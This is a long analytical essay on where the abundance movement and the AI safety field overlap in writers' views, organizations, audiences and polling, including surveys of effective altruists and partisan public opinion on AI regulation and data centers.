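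He "starkly" rejects the idea that some AI system will change the world just by existing, so quickly that nobody can influence the result. He thinks AI safety advocates reach this idea by hand-waving. When asked whether a superintelligence could really do some particular thing, they answer that of course it could, since it is a superintelligence, and then conclude that governments should ban it. This argument is circular, because it defines a superintelligence as something that can do whatever is in question.

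This is a fair criticism of many arguments about superintelligence, including some for banning it. Building a drug factory or a robot army takes materials, time and other people's cooperation, and intelligence doesn't remove every delay. But the criticism doesn't apply to Klein's worry about gradual disempowerment, which requires only that AI be useful enough for companies and armies to keep handing it more decisions, not that it be all-powerful. Ball may share some of that worry. A contents line in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists him in November as opposed to "handing off the future to AIs".

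### What the organizations want

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants enormous computing sites built quickly in the United States. Its plans, quoted by the Revolving Door Project, call for clusters that each use as much electricity as several nuclear power plants. To power them, IFP would greatly shorten environmental permitting and use every kind of energy, including gas pipelines and small reactors. Two of its staff, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta, proposed "special compute zones" where data centers and the renewable power for them could go through a faster process.

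IFP pairs this with the Launch Sequence, a collection of proposed security and science projects to prepare the country for advanced AI. This resembles the idea of speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, except that IFP wants to speed up the computing too. Whether that makes people safer depends on which moves faster, since a security project that takes four years doesn't help much if the data center takes one. It is unclear from IFP's plans whether it wants binding rules for AI companies, and it stayed off the public lists of supporters in the fights over state AI laws.

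Expecting AI to be powerful can be a reason to want faster permits. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told a House committee that once AI automates much of knowledge work, energy and manufacturing will decide which countries are competitive. That would make it more urgent to remove the rules that slow construction. Hammond also supported the FRONTIER Act, so he favors both faster construction and some oversight of the largest AI developers because of the same forecast.

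In *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish*, Frazier (2025) applies the abundance movement's diagnosis to shortages in AI. He wants a national computing system for researchers and small companies, public banks of training data, better technical education and IFP's special zones. He also argues that conflicting state laws raise costs, and urges people to put hope about AI ahead of fear. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a publication connected to the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill.

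Public computing is one of the few concrete proposals that people on every side of the argument seem to like. Frazier asks for it, Klein calls for investment in it in his May column, and Wiener included it in both of his AI safety bills. It is easier to agree on than a release rule because it restricts nobody, though it still needs funding.

Inclusive Abundance's report on the movement treats AI's demand for electricity as an opportunity. The group has also endorsed more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, so that the government can understand AI better. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, signed the same endorsement. This small overlap makes sense, since abundance writers complain that government lacks skill and AI regulators would need a great deal of it.

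Some groups that use the movement's vocabulary fit less comfortably with AI safety. Next American Era, launched in February 2026 to promote abundance principles, is run by Cheri Bustos, a former congresswoman who had lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle. The New Republic took her appointment as a sign of a pro-AI undercurrent in abundance thought that is older than the phrase "abundance agenda". Her lobbying work gives critics a reason to watch the group, but it doesn't establish the group's position on frontier models.

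The same article accused The Argument of being too close to the AI industry. Jerusalem Demsas, who founded the magazine after years of writing about housing, responded in a column, and her critic replied through the Revolving Door Project that nothing she had said contradicted the charge. But The Argument also employs Piper, the journalist who has warned about AI for years and who brought the AI safety case to Yglesias's podcast. It is probably the closest thing the two movements have to a shared magazine.

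### The Abundance conferences

Alex Trembath helped start the annual Abundance conference in 2024 and still produces it. Heins writes in *A Tribute to Alex Trembath* that Trembath has also run the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-technology environmental think tank, since January 2026. Lindsey counted 15 organizations on the 2025 conference's host committee, and an attendee quoted in Revkin's *The Abundance Challenge* recalled that about 700 people came.

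In an essay for Breakthrough Journal, written about a month before the 2026 conference, Trembath treats AI partly as a source of money. He cites an estimate that the stock market debuts of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could create up to $100 billion in new philanthropic capital, almost a fifth of what Americans give each year. Many of the people who hold it would already be inclined toward progress and abundance. He expects the movement to have more trouble using the money well than raising it.

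One use he mentions would also please effective altruists. The payments company Stripe has announced a $500 million project to eliminate respiratory infections, and better defenses against ordinary viruses could help against an engineered one too.

Trembath also lists goals the movement can't achieve without a large change in public attitudes, including ending the housing crisis, quadrupling the energy supply and "constructing the Machine God". The last is at least partly a joke, but Yudkowsky and people who agree with him think building such a thing would be a catastrophe. Trembath also groups public anger at data centers with opposition to solar farms and new housing, as signs of the same unwillingness to build. Some of the anger does come from that, but some neighbors object specifically to a gas generator or a higher electric bill, and other people fear superintelligence.

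The New Republic read the 2025 schedule as giving AI as much time as housing, although Marshall Kosloff, the master of ceremonies, wanted "nothing to do with" AI. Both could be true if the sessions were about power lines and permits, which a housing group can discuss without taking a position on whether AI could cause extinction. But a movement that campaigns for the electricity AI needs is already involved in AI, even if it has no position on what the models should be allowed to do.

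### Which views go together

| Writer | What they expect from AI | What they say about restraining it |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Takes self-improving AI seriously; doubts that hundreds of millions of jobs will vanish within five years | Doubts that the labs will act on their own warnings |
| Yglesias | Takes the risk of catastrophe seriously | Wants to prevent a reckless sprint to self-improving AI |
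| Klein | A gradual loss of human control, already beginning | Wants AI directed toward public benefit; The American Conservative counts him as a supporter of regulation |
| Pethokoukis | Superintelligence possibly soon, but no explosive growth | Dismisses a delay until 2040; opposes New York's data center moratorium |
| Ball | More important than most earlier technologies, but no sudden break | Rejects a common argument for banning superintelligence |

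All five writers expect AI to be very important, and Pethokoukis, one of the least alarmed, thinks superintelligence could come soon. So how powerful a writer expects AI to become is a poor guide to whether they want to restrain it. They differ more over whether people will be able to control it. Ball thinks human influence will last, and Pethokoukis expects economics and politics to slow AI down. Klein thinks competition will stop people from using the control they have, and Thompson sees the laboratories speeding up development while asking someone else to slow it down.

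People can also oppose a long delay and still want some binding rules. Jason Crawford supported tests before release but opposed licenses, and Hammond's colleague Daniel King wanted the FRONTIER Act to be stricter. If growth-minded writers and AI safety advocates ever agree on a law, it is more likely to require outside tests and incident reports than a pause.

These writers are not a representative sample of the abundance movement. Klein and Yglesias co-founded Vox, where Piper and Demsas also worked, so their interest in AI safety partly reflects one newsroom and the people close to it. People who think about AI a lot are also more likely to write about it. Yglesias describes constantly resisting the urge to make everything he writes about AI, while a housing organizer who never thinks about superintelligence has no reason to publish an essay on it. The movement's elected officials and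 donors may have quite different views, and most of its supporters have never had to state a view on AI risk.

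## Surveys and network studies of the movements' audiences

Ezra Klein and Matthew Yglesias take the AI safety field's warnings seriously, but their readers may not follow AI safety writers. Finding out would require counting readers, and such a count is easy to misread, as an example with invented numbers shows.

People can truthfully cite the same data to argue that two movements share an audience or that they don't. Suppose a company sends newsletters to 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 follow abundance writers and 500 follow AI safety writers. If the two interests were unrelated, a tenth of the safety readers, or 50 people, would also follow abundance writers, the same share as among all readers. If the company instead finds 200, the overlap is four times what chance predicts, but 60 percent of the safety readers and 80 percent of the abundance readers still follow only one of the two.

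The multiple also depends on the comparison population. If the 10,000 readers live in a state with a million adults, and nobody else there follows either kind of writer, the overlap expected by chance is 0.5 people (1,000 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000). The same 200 people who follow both are then 400 times the expected number. People who read any policy newsletter are unusual, so almost any two groups of them will overlap heavily compared with the general public. A fair test would therefore include another subject. If abundance readers were just as likely to follow foreign policy writers as AI writers, the overlap would be evidence that the company's customers read a lot, not that they have a particular interest in AI.

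### The missing count

Nobody appears to have published a direct measure of how many followers, subscribers or event attendees the abundance movement shares with the AI safety field. One wouldn't be hard to make, because newsletter companies have records of who subscribes to what. The organizers of the Abundance conference could also compare their registration list with an AI safety conference's without publishing any names.

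Reader surveys come closest to measuring the overlap between these audiences. In *What we learned from the Slow Boring reader survey*, Yglesias (2024) reported more than 5,000 responses from readers of his newsletter. He acknowledged that the sample wasn't random but saw no reason to expect bias on the main questions. That may be a little optimistic, since the keenest readers are usually the most likely to respond. A survey like his could show how many of his readers follow AI safety writers, but not how many of those writers' readers follow him.

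Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 readers of a blog popular among effective altruists and people who worry about AI. About 5,500 of them let the blog share their answers in a file that anyone can download. The file could be a good starting point for studying which opinions go together in that audience, but nobody seems to have used it to compare views on abundance and AI safety.

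*Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape* is compiling a public list of people and groups who could influence AI policy, including laboratories, unions, newsletter writers and John Arnold's philanthropy. It records their positions on AI, so it may eventually help measure which policy positions leaders share, but not whether they share readers. Its founders hope to "identify and fuse a new partnership for AI governance", which gives them a reason to look for common ground.

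### Five groups on X

The most ambitious network study so far came from a 2025 fellowship on using AI to improve human reasoning. A fellow began with about 50 X accounts that he considered firmly focused on high-quality discussion of AI. He found more accounts using data on whom these followed, and ranked each account by how many other highly ranked accounts followed it. He used a language model to score up to 1,000 posts from each account for relevance to AI. He then removed organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers.

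For the top 740 or so accounts, he collected about 400,000 posts written since March 2023. A language model summarized each account's views, and he used the summaries to sort the accounts into five groups. (In the names below, "P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks.)

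| Group | Main belief | Preferred course |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AGI is 5 to 10 years away and could be catastrophic, but the problems are solvable | Tests, safeguards and strong institutions while development continues |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default | An immediate moratorium, coordinated between countries |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | More computing power, more data and better algorithms lead directly to AGI | Responsible developers should get there first and solve safety problems along the way |
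| Open Source Democratizers | Leaving AI to a few closed companies is too dangerous | Open models, with rules for uses and not for the technology |
| Paradigm Skeptics | Today's models won't lead to AGI | More attention to present harms such as bias and the exploitation of workers |

None of these is an abundance group, and someone who wants faster growth could fit into at least three of them. The method would also have missed most of the abundance movement. It started from AI accounts and screened out people who rarely write about AI, which would exclude most housing campaigners. The limit of 300,000 followers probably removed some of the movement's best-known writers.

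The study also covers people who post, not their readers, and its results depend on who was in the original 50. It is still useful for planning a proper count of readers, because it shows that "AI safety writers" is too broad a category. Followers of writers who want testing may overlap with the abundance audience to a very different degree than followers of writers who want a moratorium, so a researcher's figure could be high or low depending on which writers were included.

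### Bluesky and Truth Social

A second fellow on the same project compared how people discuss AI on Bluesky, which leans left, and Truth Social, which Donald Trump's supporters favor. Each platform had about 2 million daily users. The fellows collected around 500,000 Bluesky posts and 70,000 Truth Social posts containing words related to AI. They used GPT-5 to extract claims from 10,000 posts on each platform, which produced about 34,000 claims. They grouped the claims by subject and kept 30 that were discussed often on both platforms.

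On those subjects, GPT-5 listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement. These counts don't reliably measure how often the two platforms agree, because the 30 subjects covered only 3,460 of the 20,000 posts, some of the points repeated one another, and GPT-5 sometimes missed a joke and took a post to mean the opposite of what its writer meant.

The fellows' main finding was that 64 percent of Bluesky claims were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15 percent on Truth Social. A reader pointed out that their graph seemed to contradict this. It showed that 64 percent of the Bluesky claims were only somewhat negative and 15 percent were very negative, and that Truth Social had a larger share of very negative claims.

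One co-author agreed that this was worth pointing out. He called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory" and said that it wasn't rigorous enough to support firm conclusions and that the Truth Social data weren't very good. He was much more confident that Bluesky had almost no praise for AI, because he had searched for some by hand and struggled to find any.

If the reader is correct, the angriest claims were more common on the political right, which would fit the welcome Steve Bannon's supporters have given AI safety campaigners. But the data are too weak to support much of a conclusion, and people who left X for political reasons aren't typical of either party's voters.

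### What effective altruists and AI safety researchers believe

The effective altruism movement surveys itself regularly. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, and 70 percent placed themselves on the left or center-left. Another 12 percent chose the center, 7 percent called themselves libertarian and under 5 percent were on the right.

The movement had also drifted toward the center. About 40 percent fewer people took the survey than in 2022, and one commenter suspected that leftists had quit after the movement's scandals. The survey team checked by matching people who had answered both times. Of the 228 matched respondents who had been on the left in 2022, 27 percent now called themselves center-left. The share missing from the later data was slightly higher on the left (77 percent) than on the center-left (73 percent), and highest among people right of center (about 85 percent). The team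 could match only about a quarter of the earlier respondents, but the result suggests that the drift came more from people changing their views than from leftists leaving.

Many abundance Democrats share these politics. But a center-left effective altruist may never have thought about zoning, and the survey's questions about causes don't show how many have. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarizes the answers of roughly 1,850 people. AI risk and global health tied for the highest priority, and about 70 percent of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority. Housing and economic growth in rich countries weren't among the causes in the published results.

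Highly engaged effective altruists would give 39 percent of the movement's resources to long-term causes, including catastrophic risks, and 30 percent to helping people alive today. Less engaged members would give 30 percent to long-term causes and 46 percent to helping people alive today. Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are or what a typical one believes. The survey team suspects that less engaged members are less likely to respond, so the full membership is probably less focused on AI than the results suggest.

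There is much less evidence from within the movement on regulation. In August 2025, people at both extremes of the argument over AI were claiming that effective altruists stood at the opposite extreme. Denkenberger (2025) responded in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* by asking readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to place themselves on a scale from subsidizing superintelligence to never building AGI, but only 39 people voted.

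| Position | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 5 | 13% |
| Pause AI now in some form | 10 | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 8 | 21% |
| Other regulation | 12 | 31% |
| Neutral | 2 | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safer US laboratory | 2 | 5% |

A random sample of 39 effective altruists would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The poll's 39 respondents instead chose whether to take part, and people with strong opinions about a pause had more reason to vote. But 35 of them wanted some kind of restriction, so the poll is at least evidence against the claim that effective altruists generally want AI development to go faster.

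The voters were more lenient about personal choices. About 70 percent of the 27 who answered a second question thought working at an AI laboratory was acceptable, and about half of those would accept a job making models more capable. Denkenberger suggests this may be because the second question asked what is permissible, not what is best. Matthew Barnett, who was more favorable to AI than anyone else when he commented, considered current models about as risky as smartphones and so wanted no special rules yet. He expected to support legal liability once AI agents improved.

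### AE Studio's 2024 surveys

AE Studio, a technology company that does some AI safety research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. It asked for volunteers on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related site, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response.

Around 80 percent of the effective altruists and 55 percent of the researchers called themselves progressive to some extent. Six people were conservatives, two of them effective altruists. The researchers valued liberty more highly than the effective altruists did and scored lower on compassion. More than 60 percent of the researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. How much a researcher valued liberty was the best predictor of their view on this, presumably because a pause would require the government to stop people from building something.

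Most surprisingly, effective altruists predicted one another's answers badly. They expected the community to rate AI risk as one of its two most promising causes, but on average it preferred global health and animal welfare. They also expected more than 40 percent to agree that long-term causes should be the movement's main focus, but only about a quarter did. If members misjudge their own movement by that much, confident descriptions of it by outsiders such as David Sacks deserve some suspicion.

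AE Studio designed this survey for effective altruists who weren't doing technical AI safety work, so it left out many of the people most likely to put AI first. AE Studio also asked which causes were "promising", and one reader objected that people may use that word for a small cause with room to grow, even if they think a bigger one deserves more money. Either the sample or the wording could help explain why AI tied for first place in the movement's own survey later that year.

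A researcher who had abandoned AE Studio's survey halfway suspected that mostly junior people had finished it. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the alignment researchers who took part had funding, 75 percent had done the work for over a year and 18 percent helped lead an organization. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The reply answers the concern about who took part well, but it can't show what the people who ignored the survey believed.

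By 2026 the field's leaders were thinking more about politics. In February, 59 people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk answered a survey and let the organizers publish their responses. When asked which subfields most needed significantly more resources, they put advocacy, public policy and corporate campaigns near the top of a list of 14. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 percent. Nearly three-quarters wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. Populists and abundance writers could share that fear without believing that an AI might rebel.

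The respondents' median estimate of the chance that humanity will become extinct or permanently lose control by 2100 was 25 percent. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with one set of ideas, and guessed that those ideas represented about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The organizers accepted that the event leaned that way but thought the critic exaggerated how much their reading list had influenced the answers. The survey covers people whose careers focus on catastrophic risk, so their estimates are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general expect.

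### Public opinion on AI, by party

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to choose any number of words for how they felt about it, 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 39 percent were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 18 percent optimistic.

Most respondents in two 2025 polls also supported strict rules on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three-quarters of 2,000 adults wanted strong regulation of the kind that applies to medicines. The institute campaigns for such rules, but Verasight, a survey firm, found similar support for a tougher measure. Its *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67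 percent of 1,509 adults favored a pause on AI that could outperform people at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, and 16 percent opposed it.

The wording may have raised support for the pause a little, because Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed it and mentioned no drawbacks, such as delayed medical advances or a Chinese lead in AI. Still, supporters outnumbered opponents four to one, so they would remain ahead even if some changed their minds.

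Democrats and Republicans differ more over how much AI matters to their votes. In NBC News' November 2026 exit poll, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The question combined AI with data centers and asked only how important they were, so a Republican who wants data centers built quickly could give the same answer as a Democrat who wants to ban them.

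CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which most voters thought AI did more harm than good. Most Republicans opposed a data center in their area, even though they mainly voted for Republican candidates. Republican opposition seems to have grown after July, when a Politico poll found that only 33 percent of Trump's 2024 voters opposed a data center within three miles of home, compared with 53 percent of Kamala Harris's. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reported that poll, which was conducted by Public First, a different organization from Public First Action.

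These polls suggest that an AI safety law would have supporters in both parties but that Democratic politicians face more pressure to pass one. Many Republicans who dislike AI evidently didn't dislike it enough to change their vote.

### Abundance against anti-corporate messages

Polls on abundance have mostly tested it against populism, and their sponsors usually favor one of the two. In May 2025, the progressive group Demand Progress asked 1,200 registered voters how they would react to a candidate who made each argument. In the abundance version, as given in Demand Progress' *Selected Poll Questions and Results* (2025), the candidate blames the high cost of housing, energy and roads on "bottlenecks", often well-meant regulations that organized interests and community groups exploit, and calls for pushing back against those groups. In the populist version, the candidate blames corporate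 power and corruption.

Demand Progress reported that the populist argument made 55.6 percent of voters more likely to support a candidate. The Miami Herald reported that, when asked to choose, 43 percent agreed more with the populist view and 29 percent with the abundance view. Republicans preferred the abundance view, while Democrats and independents preferred the populist one.

Abundance supporters objected to the wording. Demand Progress replied that it had described abundance generously, in the movement's own language, and that the critics were "nitpicking" (Common Dreams, 2025). The description resembles what abundance writers say about bottlenecks. But agreeing with it meant siding against community groups, while agreeing with the populist message meant siding against corporations, which most people like less. The result may therefore have more to do with which opponent each message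 named than with housing policy.

Senator Chris Murphy, a populist Democrat from Connecticut, called the either-or comparison "a weird juxtaposition". The pollsters had also tested a combined message that called for getting money out of politics, breaking up monopolies, fighting corruption, and reducing regulations that hold back government and business. In Demand Progress' *Poll Results* (2025), 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans said the message would make them more likely to support a candidate.

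The combined message's much higher score is not directly comparable with the 55.6 percent for populism alone, because the two figures come from different sets of questions. When voters saw all three messages in the shorter form, the combined one scored below pure populism and above pure abundance (Demand Progress, 2025). Adding abundance to a populist message therefore reduced its support somewhat, though the combined message remained very popular.

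The *Breaking Through on Affordability Survey Memo* (September 2025) also found that voters preferred populism to abundance, by 59 percent to 41, when asked which approach would do more to rebuild the middle class. Democrats chose populism by 42 points. But when the survey tested ten types of Democratic candidate, a "common-sense" Democrat appealed to 53 percent, a "Get Things Done" Democrat to 40 percent and a "People Over Profits" Democrat to 36 percent. "Get Things Done" is close to how abundance politicians describe themselves, so voters may like the promise of competence more than arguments about red tape.

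The abundance movement has since commissioned research of its own. Inclusive Abundance's *Democrats Don’t Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance* (2026) argues that abundance is a way of getting things done that any Democrat can use, and names New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as an example. For the report, Blue Rose Research interviewed 3,007 people in 50 of the most competitive House districts and adjusted the results to represent likely voters nationally. Inclusive Abundance says it wasn't trying to poll the Democratic base, so the survey doesn't show which message would win a primary in a safe seat like Alex Bores's, where the base decides.

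### Why two majorities may be different voters

Majority support for faster construction in one poll and for strict AI rules in another doesn't establish that a majority wants both. In a group of 100 voters, 60 might want housing built faster and 70 might want AI regulated. The number who want both could be as high as 60, if everyone who wants faster housing also wants AI regulated. It could be as low as 30, if all 40 voters who don't want faster housing are among the 70 who want AI regulated. A candidate with both positions could therefore have anywhere from 30 to 60 percent of voters behind the whole program, and the two polls would have the same results throughout that range.

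The same calculation works with real numbers from the Demand Progress poll, because the same respondents answered questions about both arguments and could like both. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Voters | More likely to back an abundance candidate | More likely to back a populist candidate | Smallest possible share for both | Largest possible share for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
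| Democrats | 32.6% | 72.5% | 5.1% | 32.6% |
| Independents | 40.6% | 55.4% | 0% | 40.6% |
| Republicans | 58.8% | 39.6% | 0% | 39.6% |

The share of Democrats who like abundance and also like populism could be almost all of them or fewer than one in six. A high share would help a Democrat who wants to combine the two, while a low share would mean that each argument attracts a different part of the party. Demand Progress could find out which is true by counting the people in its existing data who liked both.

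For abundance and AI regulation, even limits on the overlap are unavailable, because no published poll seems to have asked the same people about both. Blue Rose Research came fairly close in December 2025, when it asked whether big corporations should be free to charge whatever the market allows. Only 22 percent thought so. Six weeks later, it asked about AI's effect on society in a separate survey of 8,559 people. The totals can't show whether people who distrust corporate pricing also fear AI. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, asked about 5,600 adults in early 2025 about effective giving, several of the movement's causes and AI. Its data could help show whether ordinary people who like effective altruist ideas also worry about AI.

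*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), an article in the magazine The Argument, uses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June to show how voters' answers to two questions about AI overlapped. Twenty-seven percent thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, and 6 percent ranked AI among their two most important issues.

In early summer, voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were barely more likely than voters as a whole to rank it among their top two issues. Of all voters, 27 percent expected extinction, but 25 percent expected it and didn't rank AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2 percent who did both. Those voters made up about 7 percent of the people who expected extinction, compared with the 6 percent of all voters who ranked AI that high. Rounding could move the 7 percent figure by a couple of points. The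 break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings may have since strengthened the connection between expecting extinction and treating AI as a priority.
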